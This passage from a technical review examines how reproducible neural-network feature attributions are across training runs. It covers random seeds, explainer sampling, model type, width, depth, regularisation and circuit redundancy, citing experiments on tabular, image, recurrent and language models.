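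The 64 features of the handwritten digits are the pixels of an 8-by-8 image. With an MLP, the digits followed the same general pattern as the tabular data. This suggests that using image data is not enough to remove the effect of initial weights, although such tiny images differ from photographs in many ways.

The researchers also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 input contains about 307 values, while the top 10% of a small table contains only a few. This difference can't explain average overlap, because two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, whether there are 20 features or 3,000. Having more features only makes the overlap less variable.

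Training settings are another possible explanation. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.001 for the MLPs and 0.1 for ResNet-20. Both used the same weight decay, which gradually shrinks any differences between initial weights that the data don't constrain. The spoken-letter MLPs with batches of 32 and the CIFAR-10 networks with batches of 256 both trained for about 17,600 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, weight decay would shrink an unconstrained difference by about 2% in the MLPs and by about 83% in ResNet-20.

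This calculation leaves out much of what happens in a deep network, but it shows that the image networks may have kept less of their initial randomness for reasons unrelated to images or convolutions. Training both architectures on the same datasets at each learning rate would distinguish between these possibilities.

Pairwise overlap also doesn't show how much signal remains once many maps are averaged, which is what Woerl and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio measures.

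### Separating the network from the explainer

Computing the gradients in these experiments involves no sampling, but most SHAP software samples. Hwang and colleagues therefore varied either the model seed or the explainer seed, which selects the background rows, and kept the other fixed. They did five runs of each kind and compared all ten pairs within each kind for every person in the test data. The training data stayed the same.

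The experiments covered decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, MLPs and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. On two small datasets, Diabetes (392 people) and German Credit (988), changing the model generally altered the attributions more than changing the background did, with exceptions for some model types. On two large datasets, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 people each), changing the background altered them more.

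The reversal makes sense if two kinds of variance add up. When the software evaluates every set of features, an interventional Shapley value computed with K background rows is the average of K values, each computed with a single row. If single-row values have variance v, and the K rows are a small random sample from a large dataset, the total variance over runs in which both seeds change is approximately

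V(model) + v/K

Here V(model) is the variance that would remain with a complete background. More training data can reduce V(model) by making retrained models more alike, but it doesn't reduce v/K. If K stays at 100, as it did in the main experiments, explainer noise can become the larger part of the variance as the dataset grows.

A larger background reduces that noise. With a fixed FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the three most important features for a person changed between two explainer runs in 49% of comparisons when the background had 100 rows, and in 19% when it had 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows as the background eliminated the changes, because every run then used the same rows. The finding that explainer noise dominates on large datasets therefore applies to backgrounds of 100 rows, not to SHAP in general.

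The noise was large enough to change which feature ranked first. With 100 background rows, two explanations of the same FT-Transformer's prediction had different top features in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, 6% on Diabetes and 4% on German Credit.

Conditional Shapley values also vary from run to run. When Hwang and colleagues estimated them repeatedly for a fixed FT-Transformer on the Diabetes dataset, the top feature differed in 5.2% of comparisons, versus 7.1% for interventional values.

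The two seeds don't separate the sources perfectly, for two reasons:

- **The model seed also affected the choice of settings.** For an MLP, the search could select one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units, or two layers with 128 and 64. Two model seeds could therefore produce different architectures, which is a change in capacity and not run-to-run instability. The effect may be worse on small datasets. On Diabetes, the search compared settings on only about 63 people, so small random differences could decide the winner.
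- **The explainer seed didn't control all the sampling.** With 16 features, German Credit has 65,536 sets of features, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the two kinds of neural network. The other three datasets have at most 10 features, so the software could evaluate every set.

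### Why the breast cancer ratio is different

Caraker and colleagues found an 8-to-1 ratio in favour of model change on breast cancer data. This is consistent with the results above, because the dataset has only 569 samples, and Hwang and colleagues also found that changing the model generally had the larger effect on small datasets.

The size of the ratio is harder to compare. Caraker and colleagues counted pairs of features that changed places in a ranking for the whole dataset, while Hwang and colleagues compared attributions for individual people. The breast cancer networks also had different training rows, which probably increased the model's share. The 8-to-1 figure was calculated with 50 background rows, and the same networks gave about 21 to 1 with 200. The ratio therefore depends on the explainer's settings as well as the networks and the data.

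### Does the type of model matter more than the seed?

All the evidence so far concerns differences within one type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) argues that differences between types matter much more. A hypothesis class is the set of functions a type of model can represent, such as all linear models or all models built from decision trees.

The main experiment used 24 datasets, four tree-based methods and logistic regression. It compared SHAP rankings only for inputs that all five models labeled the same way, about 68% of the total. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

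This gap is to be expected because a tree-based model can represent interactions, such as a benefit from experience that depends on education. A feature's Shapley value in such a model can therefore depend on the values of other features, whereas its interventional Shapley value in a linear model does not.

On the Adult census data, the attributions for XGBoost were largest for marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression were largest for education, sex and age. For 199 of 200 people who received the same prediction from both models, at least one of the top three features differed. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model a company used.

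But these models share labels, not necessarily scores. Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against 81.8–82.7% for the tree-based methods. The 3.5-percentage-point gap between it and the best of them is wider than the largest tolerance Apicella and colleagues used, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing models that aren't equally accurate.

Thackshanaramana regards a smaller experiment on 20 datasets as the central result. With the same training data, the rank correlation was exactly 1.000 between two XGBoost models with different seeds and 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap.

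The perfect score is almost certainly an artefact of the default settings the models used. With these settings, XGBoost trains each tree on all the rows and columns, so the seed has no effect. The experiment in effect compared each model with itself, so it provides no evidence about models whose training is random.

Another comparison included MLPs, and its results are more relevant here. The last column gives the share of comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5.

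| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree-based with tree-based | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural with neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear with tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural with tree-based | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear with neural | 0.51 | 47% |

Attributions from linear and tree-based models agree much more with those from models of the same type than with those from other types. The difference is small for neural networks. Attributions from two MLPs had a mean correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for an MLP and a model of another type. Retraining an MLP could therefore change its attributions almost as much as replacing it with a different type of model.

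Thackshanaramana calls the neural result a limitation of the account and suggests that different initial weights and training orders lead the networks to different solutions. This suggestion agrees with the tabular results of Apicella and colleagues. Thackshanaramana's study is good evidence that choosing between a linear and a tree-based model affects the explanation, but it doesn't show that the seed is unimportant for neural networks.

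The paper also gives a theorem that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists as the amount of data grows. One step of the proof is the claim that two tree-based models with the same predictions end up with the same Shapley values, on the assumption that both approach the same function on the data distribution. That would be enough for exact conditional values, but interventional values also depend on outputs away from the data, as the example of two equal features showed. More data of the same kind need not make the two models' outputs agree there.

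### Instability without a measure of redundancy

None of these experiments measured whether the trained networks were redundant. Watson and colleagues came closest by comparing layers between runs. They found differences in the earlier layers and inferred that the attributions differ because they depend on the whole network. But networks with very different middle layers can compute the same function, and their SHAP values and integrated gradients would be identical. Differences between layers are therefore compatible with unstable attributions but don't explain them.

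The effect of initial weights is ambiguous in the same way. A redundant network might learn several pathways that can do the same job, and its initial weights might determine which one it relies on. But the linear model with two equal features also depends on its initial weights, even though it has no hidden units that could be redundant. Both explanations predict that networks with different initial weights will agree less than networks with different batch orders. Apicella and colleagues explicitly avoid drawing conclusions about internal mechanisms from their attributions.

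Their 8,000 networks would be a good starting point for testing directly whether the redundancy measured in each pool predicts the overlap. But every network used a dropout rate of 0.5, and all the networks for a given dataset had the same architecture. If their redundancy was also similar, even a strong effect of redundancy on the attributions would be hard to detect.

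## Experiments that vary width, depth and regularisation

Experiments with image classifiers in 2023 and 2024 found that input gradients agreed more between runs in wider networks. One might expect the opposite, because a network with more parameters can represent more functions. Caraker and colleagues suggested that this flexibility might explain their networks' unstable rankings. The results for depth are less consistent. Regularisation can change which features rank highest even in models where the seed has no effect.

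### Signal and noise in image classifiers

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks each of VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, whose names give their number of layers. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The ResNet18s had similar accuracy, classifying between 87.4% and 89.1% of the Imagenette validation images correctly.

The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the attribution maps over the 30 networks, averaged over images, for the two ResNets. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

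| Attribution | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.365 | 0.308 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.554 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
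| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.253 | 1.112 | 0.680 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.593 | 1.373 |

Only Grad-CAM has ratios above 1, meaning that its signal is larger than its noise. VGG19 follows the same pattern, except that its top-layer Grad-CAM ratio falls to 0.816 on CIFAR-10.

These ratios translate into agreement between two runs. If the runs deviate independently from the mean map μ, the expected product of their maps is ‖μ‖², while each map's expected squared length is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Their cosine similarity is therefore about

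SNR² / (1 + SNR²)

For ResNet18 on Imagenette, this gives 0.26 for input gradients, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM. In some hand-picked examples, such as a photograph of a golf ball, one network's gradient and the mean map highlighted almost entirely different areas.

Grad-CAM's advantage comes partly from its low resolution. For ResNet18 and images of this size, the top layer has only a 4 by 4 grid, so two networks can agree on the map without agreeing on the details inside each cell. Grad-CAM's SNR is therefore good evidence that the rough location is reproducible, but not that the attributions of individual pixels are.

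SHAP's low SNR may partly reflect noise from the explainer itself. Woerl and colleagues treat every attribution method as deterministic, although SHAP and LIME usually rely on random sampling. The measured SNR is also slightly too high, because an average of 30 maps still contains some noise. With no signal at all, it would be about 1/√30, or 0.18. Correcting for this lowers SHAP's SNR from 0.386 to about 0.34.

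The training recipe also affects the SNR. The networks in the table were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, using a learning rate that rose to 0.01 and then fell. When the researchers trained another 30 ResNet18s with ordinary gradient descent, the SNR of the input gradients was 0.79, compared with 0.59 with Adam. They call the two values similar, and both are below 1, but the difference is larger than that between ResNet18 and ResNet101. A comparison of two architectures under one recipe could therefore partly reflect how well the recipe suits each.

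### Varying width, depth and nonlinearity separately

To separate these influences, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers, between 4 and 128 filters in the first layer, and a linear classifier on top. A filter detects one small pattern anywhere in the image, and the number of filters is the network's width. The researchers also switched ReLU and max-pooling on and off. Both are sources of nonlinearity, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They trained 20 networks for every combination and measured the SNR of the input gradients.

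The SNR rose with network width and fell with depth. Nonlinearity had the largest effect, with either ReLU or max-pooling sharply lowering the SNR when added.

Woerl and colleagues attribute the effect of width to averaging. If w pathways contribute equally to the gradient and deviate independently from run to run, the SNR grows in proportion to √w. Going from 4 to 128 filters would multiply it by √32, or about 5.7.

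They judge by eye that the curves are consistent with a square root, and they don't measure how the pathways vary, although the prediction is sensitive to it. By the formula for correlated pathways given earlier, a correlation of only 0.05 between the deviations would reduce the predicted increase from 5.7-fold to about 2.2-fold. The measured SNR also has a floor of about 0.22 for 20 networks, which would flatten the curve wherever the true ratio is small.

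Width helped even in networks with no nonlinearity, which can represent only linear functions. The researchers suggest that training hadn't fully converged. Another possible reason is that the data leave some slopes unconstrained. Some pixels near the edge of a Fashion-MNIST picture are black in almost every example, so their weights have almost no effect on the loss. The gradients were also taken from single logits, which include a random component shared by all logits. More training would not remove either kind of noise.

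Woerl and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of nonlinearity. Training may amplify small numerical differences, or different runs may settle in different local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Their experiment doesn't separate the two. A third possible explanation is that fewer training images constrain each gradient in a ReLU network, because the gradient depends on which units an image activates. A linear network has the same gradient for every image, so the whole training set helps to determine it.

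### A hundred networks at each width

Wang, Siskind and Wang studied width on a larger scale in *Great Minds Think Alike* (NeurIPS 2024). They trained ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, which contain small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively. They used a shallow and a deep variant of each architecture and five main widths, with 100 seeds for each width.

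In the shallow convolutional family, the four layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, with k between 10 and 160. The number of weights grows roughly as k², so the widest networks had about 250 times as many as the narrowest. If more parameters made attributions less stable, the effect should have been easy to see.

The cosine similarity between two networks' input gradients rose with width. It also rose for the gradients of the probabilities, so the logits' shared random component can't be the whole explanation. The similarities were close to zero before training, which rules out an artefact of the architecture or the measure.

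The rise wasn't steady on CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, where similarity had another peak at about k = 10 and fell before rising again. Wang and colleagues connect this with double descent, in which test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data. For a given width, similarity was lower on the harder datasets.

Gradients can be more similar without being very similar. In one of their experiments, the gradients of separately trained networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.075. This is clearly above chance, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and the cosine similarity between unrelated gradients of that size would rarely be more than 0.04 from zero. But it corresponds to an SNR of only about 0.29.

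### Why a narrow network can resemble a wide one more than its own kind

The researchers also compared networks of different widths and found that a narrow network's gradients were more similar to a wide network's than to another narrow network's, even though the two narrow networks differed only in their seeds.

For a given image, we scale each network's gradient to length 1, so that only its direction remains. Let m₁ be the average of these directions over narrow networks and m₂ the average over wide ones. Each average has length 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction, and is much shorter if their directions are scattered, because they partly cancel.

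Separately trained networks are independent, so the expected cosine similarity of a narrow and a wide network is the product of the two averages:

m₁ · m₂ = R₁R₂ cos θ

Here R₁ and R₂ are the lengths of the averages and θ is the angle between them. Two networks of the same width have the same average direction, so their expected similarity is R₁² if both are narrow and R₂² if both are wide.

Suppose R₁ = 0.2, R₂ = 0.4 and the two averages point in the same direction.

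| Pair | Expected cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Narrow and narrow | 0.04 |
| Narrow and wide | 0.08 |
| Wide and wide | 0.16 |

An inaccurate thermometer likewise agrees better with an accurate one than with another inaccurate one, because only one of the two readings then has a large error.

This can happen even when the averages point in different directions. A narrow network resembles a wide one more than it resembles another narrow one whenever cos θ is greater than R₁/R₂. In the example, that ratio is 0.5, so the averages could be almost 60 degrees apart. This result alone is therefore weak evidence that networks of all widths share one average direction.

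Wang and colleagues have better evidence because they estimated the averages directly from 100 networks at each width. Within one architecture, the averages for different widths had cosine similarities close to 1, so widening a network mostly reduces the scatter around a direction that narrow networks already share.

They checked this by using the gradients to attack networks. They used one network's gradient to choose a small change to an image that should lower the score of the correct class, then measured how far the score fell in another network. Gradients from wide networks worked against narrow ones, but not the reverse. The average direction worked better than any single network's gradient, so the average predicts how other networks respond to changes in the image.

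However, the average direction differs between architectures. Convolutional networks and ResNets agreed less with each other than with networks of the same type. Wang and colleagues suggest that the average reflects the dataset more than any single model, but it must also reflect the architecture. Even a perfectly stable gradient could therefore partly describe the type of network rather than the images.

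### Scatter or separate groups?

Runs can scatter around an average because they all use the same features with small random deviations, or because different runs use different features. The average direction would be a fair summary in the first case, but in the second it might not describe any individual network.

Wang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of the same width on CIFAR-10 to see whether their gradients were spread evenly around the average. For each image, they sorted the networks into ten groups by how similar their gradients were to the average, then averaged the gradients within each group. The group averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with the overall average, which the researchers take as evidence of an even spread.

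The test can't rule out separate groups of networks. Suppose half the networks have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), which could happen if each run relies on one of two equal features. Both gradients are equally similar to the overall average, so the test would put these networks in one group, and that group's average would match the overall average exactly. The result is compatible with runs that each use one of several pathways.

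### Depth

The evidence on depth is harder to interpret than the evidence on width. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, every added layer lowered the SNR. In the table of ResNets, ResNet101 has a lower SNR than ResNet18 in 11 of 16 comparisons, including both comparisons for input gradients. The exceptions include top-layer Grad-CAM on Imagenette, where ResNet101's SNR is clearly higher. ResNet101 also has more channels in its later layers, so the two networks differ in width as well as depth.

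Wang and colleagues write that their hypothesis of growing agreement also holds for depth, but in the same sentence they describe depth as positively related to dispersion, which would mean that agreement falls as depth increases. Their appendix tests depth more cleanly by comparing networks of one to five layers, all with the same width. The most similar gradients came from networks of similar depth, not simply from the deepest ones.

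This pattern differs from the one for width. If networks of all depths shared one average direction, the similarity between a shallow and a deep network would lie between the values for two shallow networks and two deep ones. Instead, networks are more similar to others of similar depth, which suggests that the average direction changes with depth. In this test, each layer also came with a pooling step that halves the image's resolution, which could be the reason.

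The two studies agree about width but not clearly about depth, so they support the claim that "larger networks are more stable" only if "larger" means wider.

### Different training, same effect of width

The studies' agreement about width is more convincing because they trained their networks differently. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and slowly fell. They studied networks with a training loss below 0.001, which fitted almost every training image with high confidence. They also tried Adam and two other optimisers, other learning rates and batch sizes from 64 to 512, and agreement between networks still rose with width.

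Both groups also tested how much the initial weights contribute. When Woerl and colleagues started all their ResNet18s from the same weights, the SNR rose from 0.69 to 0.83, and the highlighted areas still varied between runs. Wang and colleagues got these average similarities:

| What two networks share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Neither initial weights nor batch order | 0.0753 |
| Batch order | 0.0758 |
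| Initial weights, first set | 0.0879 |
| Initial weights, second set | 0.0855 |

Because the gradients have length 1, their total variance is 1 − 0.0753, or about 0.925. Sharing the initial weights adds about 0.011 to the similarity, and sharing the batch order adds 0.0005. Together these account for little more than 1% of the variance, and almost all of the variance depends on the combination of initial weights and batch order, along with any nondeterminism in the hardware. Changing either one alone leads to a solution nearly as different as changing both.

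This agrees with Apicella and colleagues, who found that the source of randomness mattered much less on image data than on tabular data. It also means that fixing the initial weights would do little to make such networks' gradients reproducible. Wang and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the influence of initial weights further.

### Small vision transformers

Wang and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with 100 seeds at each of four widths. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here 4 by 4 pixels, and uses attention heads to combine information from different patches. All the networks had eight layers and 8 dimensions per head. The wider networks had more heads, from 5 per layer in the narrowest to 40 in the widest.

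Gradients also became more alike with width in these transformers, so the effect is not specific to convolutions, but they were much more scattered overall than in the convolutional networks. The widest transformer represented each patch with only 320 numbers, and all of them started from random weights. Large language models are far bigger, and people usually fine-tune them from shared pretrained weights, so the result may not carry over to them.

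### Recurrent networks trained to the same error

In both image studies, the wider networks may simply have been better classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that test loss was closely related to how near a network's gradients were to the average direction. Wider networks had lower loss and gradients nearer to that direction, so it is hard to tell whether the closeness is due to width or accuracy.

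Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, controlled for part of this. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden activities back into itself. They trained 3,400 of them on four tasks, such as holding a value in memory or keeping track of a position from a series of movements. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error on the training data, so the networks they compared had similar training performance. For each condition they measured how much 50 networks differed in three ways:

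- **Behaviour:** their outputs on sequences twice as long as those in training.
- **Dynamics:** the way their hidden activities changed over time.
- **Weights:** the connections between hidden units, after matching up the units as well as possible, since their numbering is arbitrary.

Widening a network usually pushes it towards "lazy" learning, in which its features stay close to their random starting values. To control for this, they also rescaled the output so that features changed to a similar degree in networks of every width. The image studies mention no such control.

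On all four tasks, wider networks differed less in all three ways. Training with a structural penalty also reduced all three differences, whether the penalty drove many weights to zero or confined activity to a few main patterns.

Huang and Rajan did not measure attributions. Their behavioural result is the most relevant, because wider networks agreed more on unusual inputs, and interventional Shapley values depend on outputs for such inputs. But the unusual inputs in their experiments were longer sequences, while interventional Shapley values use inputs that mix features of two examples. Networks can also have similar outputs but different gradients.

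Their other experiments show that networks with similar internal activity can still behave differently. Making networks change their features more strongly during training made their dynamics more alike from run to run, but their behaviour on longer sequences less alike. Someone who compared only hidden activities on familiar inputs would have concluded that the networks had become more consistent. Harder tasks also made the dynamics more similar and the weights less similar.

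### Regularisation and the choice of genes

Structural penalties made the recurrent networks more alike, but the strength of a penalty can also determine which features a model relies on. The clearest example uses logistic regression, where the seed has no effect. Successive versions of *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) report different experiments, and the gene-activity study described earlier comes from the October 2026 version.

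In that version, the features were the activities of 1,000 genes, and the penalty on squared weights varied by a factor of a million. Strongly and weakly penalised models made the same prediction for about 99% of samples but differed in some of their most important genes.

The differences were systematic. Of twelve genes typical of strongly penalised models, ten differed between tumours and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites in the body. Only five of the genes typical of weakly penalised models did so. Several of the others differed in opposite directions at different sites, as expected of genes that mark tissue type.

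Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each tried ten penalty strengths on ten splits of the data and averaged the attributions. Each simulated researcher did this twice, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with a range centred on weak ones. Researchers would normally treat this range as a minor technical setting. The mean accuracies of the two ranges differed by 0.06 percentage points. After the 25 genes important in both regimes were set aside, the two shortlists of ten genes for further study shared only 2.4 genes on average.

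For comparison, Bensmail trained 100 models on each of 100 data splits, changing only the seed within each split. Boosted trees that sampled 80% of the rows and columns had SHAP attributions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. This result is more informative than Thackshanaramana's perfect score for XGBoost because here the seed did change the models.

For the deep network, the average was 0.86. The minority of runs with reversed logit attributions formed a separate group in 79 of the 100 splits, averaging 3 of the 100 runs. LIME attributions of the probability showed no such group, which is consistent with a shift shared by all the logits, although the attribution method also changed.

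Whether regularisation matters more than the seed depends on the measure. By Bensmail's figures, the SHAP attributions of the 10,000 logistic regressions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.94, so a millionfold change in the penalty altered their overall direction less than the seed did in the deep network. The penalty's effect stands out because a given strength brings in the same genes on most splits. The comparison also involves two kinds of model, so a fairer one would vary both the seed and the penalty in the deep network.

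### Earlier versions of the study

The January 2026 version used logistic regression and random forests on breast cancer data and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Bensmail reported that attributions from repeated training often formed separate groups, which would mean the models had a few distinct ways of solving the task.

The method could produce two separate groups even from a gradual trend. It subtracted the average attribution from each run's attribution and scaled the result to length 1. If the attributions change smoothly along a straight line as the penalty changes, these two steps move every run on one side of the average to the same point and every run on the other side to the opposite point.

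An intermediate version dropped the subtraction and added neural networks with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, trained with different seeds. On the Adult Income census data, the attributions formed two groups in each of five splits, with 200 runs per split and mean accuracies between 85.2% and 85.5%. The attributions formed a single group on the breast cancer data.

The October version gives a reason to be careful with the Adult result. When Bensmail shuffled the gene data's labels, the grouping procedure still found about two groups, and the paper now says that a count of groups isn't evidence on its own. One example from the intermediate version doesn't depend on grouping. Two networks gave the same person probabilities that both rounded to 0.500 and differed by 0.0001, but capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one and only weakly in the other. A difference in the prediction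 can't explain this difference in attributions.

The single group on the breast cancer data is compatible with the finding by Caraker and colleagues that 87% of feature pairs were unstable in networks trained on the same dataset. Runs can form a single group that is wide enough for many features of similar importance to swap ranks. Caraker and colleagues also changed the training data between runs, whereas Bensmail kept it fixed within each split.

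The versions also differ about the role of correlated features. In January, Bensmail found several groups in artificial data with uncorrelated features when the penalty varied, and concluded that correlation wasn't the cause. In the October version, duplicating one informative feature produced several groups, while replacing the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them left only one, so Bensmail no longer rules out correlation between genes as the cause. Correlation of this kind is redundancy in the input data, not in the hidden units.

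### Why changing the width doesn't isolate redundancy

The width experiments are evidence against the claim that more capacity automatically makes attributions less stable, but mainly for input gradients of image classifiers. Neither image study varied width systematically for SHAP or integrated gradients, and neither used tabular data, where correlated columns can dominate the ranking.

None of the studies measured redundancy, so they don't show whether it explains the benefit of width. Casper and colleagues found that the number of spare units more than doubles when width doubles, so the wider networks were probably more redundant. But width also changed the networks' accuracy and perhaps how far their features changed during training.

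The square-root rise in SNR is also inconclusive. Doimo and colleagues found a similar law for test error, but it applies only to networks wide enough to contain clones. Woerl and colleagues started with as few as 4 filters, where additional filters may mostly detect new patterns. Averaging over filters that detect different patterns can also raise SNR. If one filter responds to a vertical edge at a pixel and another to a change in brightness there, both contribute to that pixel's gradient, and their deviations can partly cancel even though neither filter could replace the other.

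Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a wide network behaves like an average of several narrower ones. They plotted test loss against closeness to the average direction, first for single networks of increasing width and then for ensembles of increasing size. The two relationships were much the same, but any other change that reduces both noise and error could also produce this pattern.

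The recurrent networks became more alike both when they were widened and when they were trained with a penalty that drives weights to zero. Widening adds spare connections, while the penalty probably removes them, so one would expect opposite effects if redundancy were the main influence.

The pools of 100 networks that Wang and colleagues trained at each width would allow a more direct test. Networks in one pool have the same capacity but may differ in redundancy. Researchers could measure each network's redundancy and test accuracy, then check whether more redundant networks have gradients closer to the average of the others than equally accurate but less redundant networks do. If they don't, the benefit of width must come from something else, or redundancy must vary too little within a pool to have a visible effect.

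## Evidence from circuits and hidden representations

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network, such as its answers on one task. If several circuits can each reproduce the behaviour, the network seems redundant. Studies of circuits and hidden representations report several kinds of variation, most of which can't affect input attributions.

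| What varies | What stays fixed | Can input attributions change? |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit that a search finds in one trained network | The network | No |
| The features that an interpreting tool finds in one trained network | The network | No |
| The coordinates in which networks store the same hidden information | The function | No |
| The internal computation of separately trained networks | The architecture and training data | Yes, if the networks compute different functions |

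The answers apply to input gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, all of which depend only on the function.

### Counting circuits in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their search had two steps:

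1. They ran each possible circuit as if it were a complete network, with everything else removed, and kept the circuits that made no mistakes on the validation data. There were 85.
2. They looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. A reading translates each unit's activity into 0 or 1, and it is valid if every unit's value follows from the values of its inputs through some gate. The circuits had 536 valid readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

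XOR allows many interpretations because different intermediate steps lead to the same answer. For example, it can be written as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate formulas and searched for units that matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if overwriting those units changed the output as the formula predicted. The search found matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

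The researchers then trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer on various logic gates. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates.

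These counts are a poor measure of redundancy. Suppose one circuit produces the answer by itself and ten other connections have no effect on the answer. Each of the ten can be included or left out, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid circuits that all share the same mechanism.

The number of candidate circuits also grows rapidly with width. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k units and one output has k² + 3k connections, which is 10 for k = 2 and 40 for k = 5. The number of possible subsets of connections therefore rises about a billionfold, while the median number of readings rose about 24,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Still, the number of readings can rise steeply even if the share of subsets that work is falling.

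*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar experiments. Wider layers again had more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway even though the number of redundant circuits increased.

### Different circuits with the same function

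Researchers can't list every circuit in larger networks, so they use search algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between the circuits found this way reflect different mechanisms. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a repeated sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the models had to predict D. For each model, the researchers ran the search three times on each of five word sets, four grouped by word frequency and one mixed as a control, which produced 75 circuits.

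The search starts with the whole network and removes a connection whenever replacing its signal with one from a scrambled input hardly changes the output. If two connections can do the same job, the search can remove either one, but it must then keep the other. Small differences in the test words can affect which one it keeps.

In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet a circuit's accuracy barely changed when the researchers tested it on the data from another search in that band. Connections that appeared for only one band also helped on the others. Adding them to the connections common to all bands improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own band.

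Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the hidden activity at the final word of one input into the processing of another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, even when the two inputs came from different bands. This test is less informative than the transfer test because the copied activity may already contain the answer. If it does, the result shows that the model stores answers in the same format for rare and common words, but not that it finds them in the same way.

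A positive control makes the overall result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct tests confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit analysis detected the difference. The analysis might still miss finer differences in the Pythia models, such as those between features inside one component.

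Some tasks do seem to involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found pairs in which neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. These failures to transfer are better evidence of distinct mechanisms than differences in structure alone. But the study used a different search method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited that method to circuits of the same size as their own, it recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, so some of the failures might reflect incomplete circuits.

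The apparent overlap between circuits also depends on the size of the parts being compared. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components share many of them even when the tasks are unrelated, while circuits made of individual neurons vary from one example of a task to the next. An overlap figure such as 30% therefore means little unless it is clear what counts as a part.

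### Backup heads

In a language model, attention heads move information between positions in the text. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write this name to the output.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one as a difference in logits, which is normally 2.57. Removing all three name-mover heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

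Testing one head at a time understates the importance of heads that can do the same job, as it does for hidden units. Suppose two heads each supply a signal of 1 and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. Shapley values would give each head 1/2, because they also count what each head adds when the other is absent. Input attributions that remove one feature at a time have the same problem when two features carry the same information.

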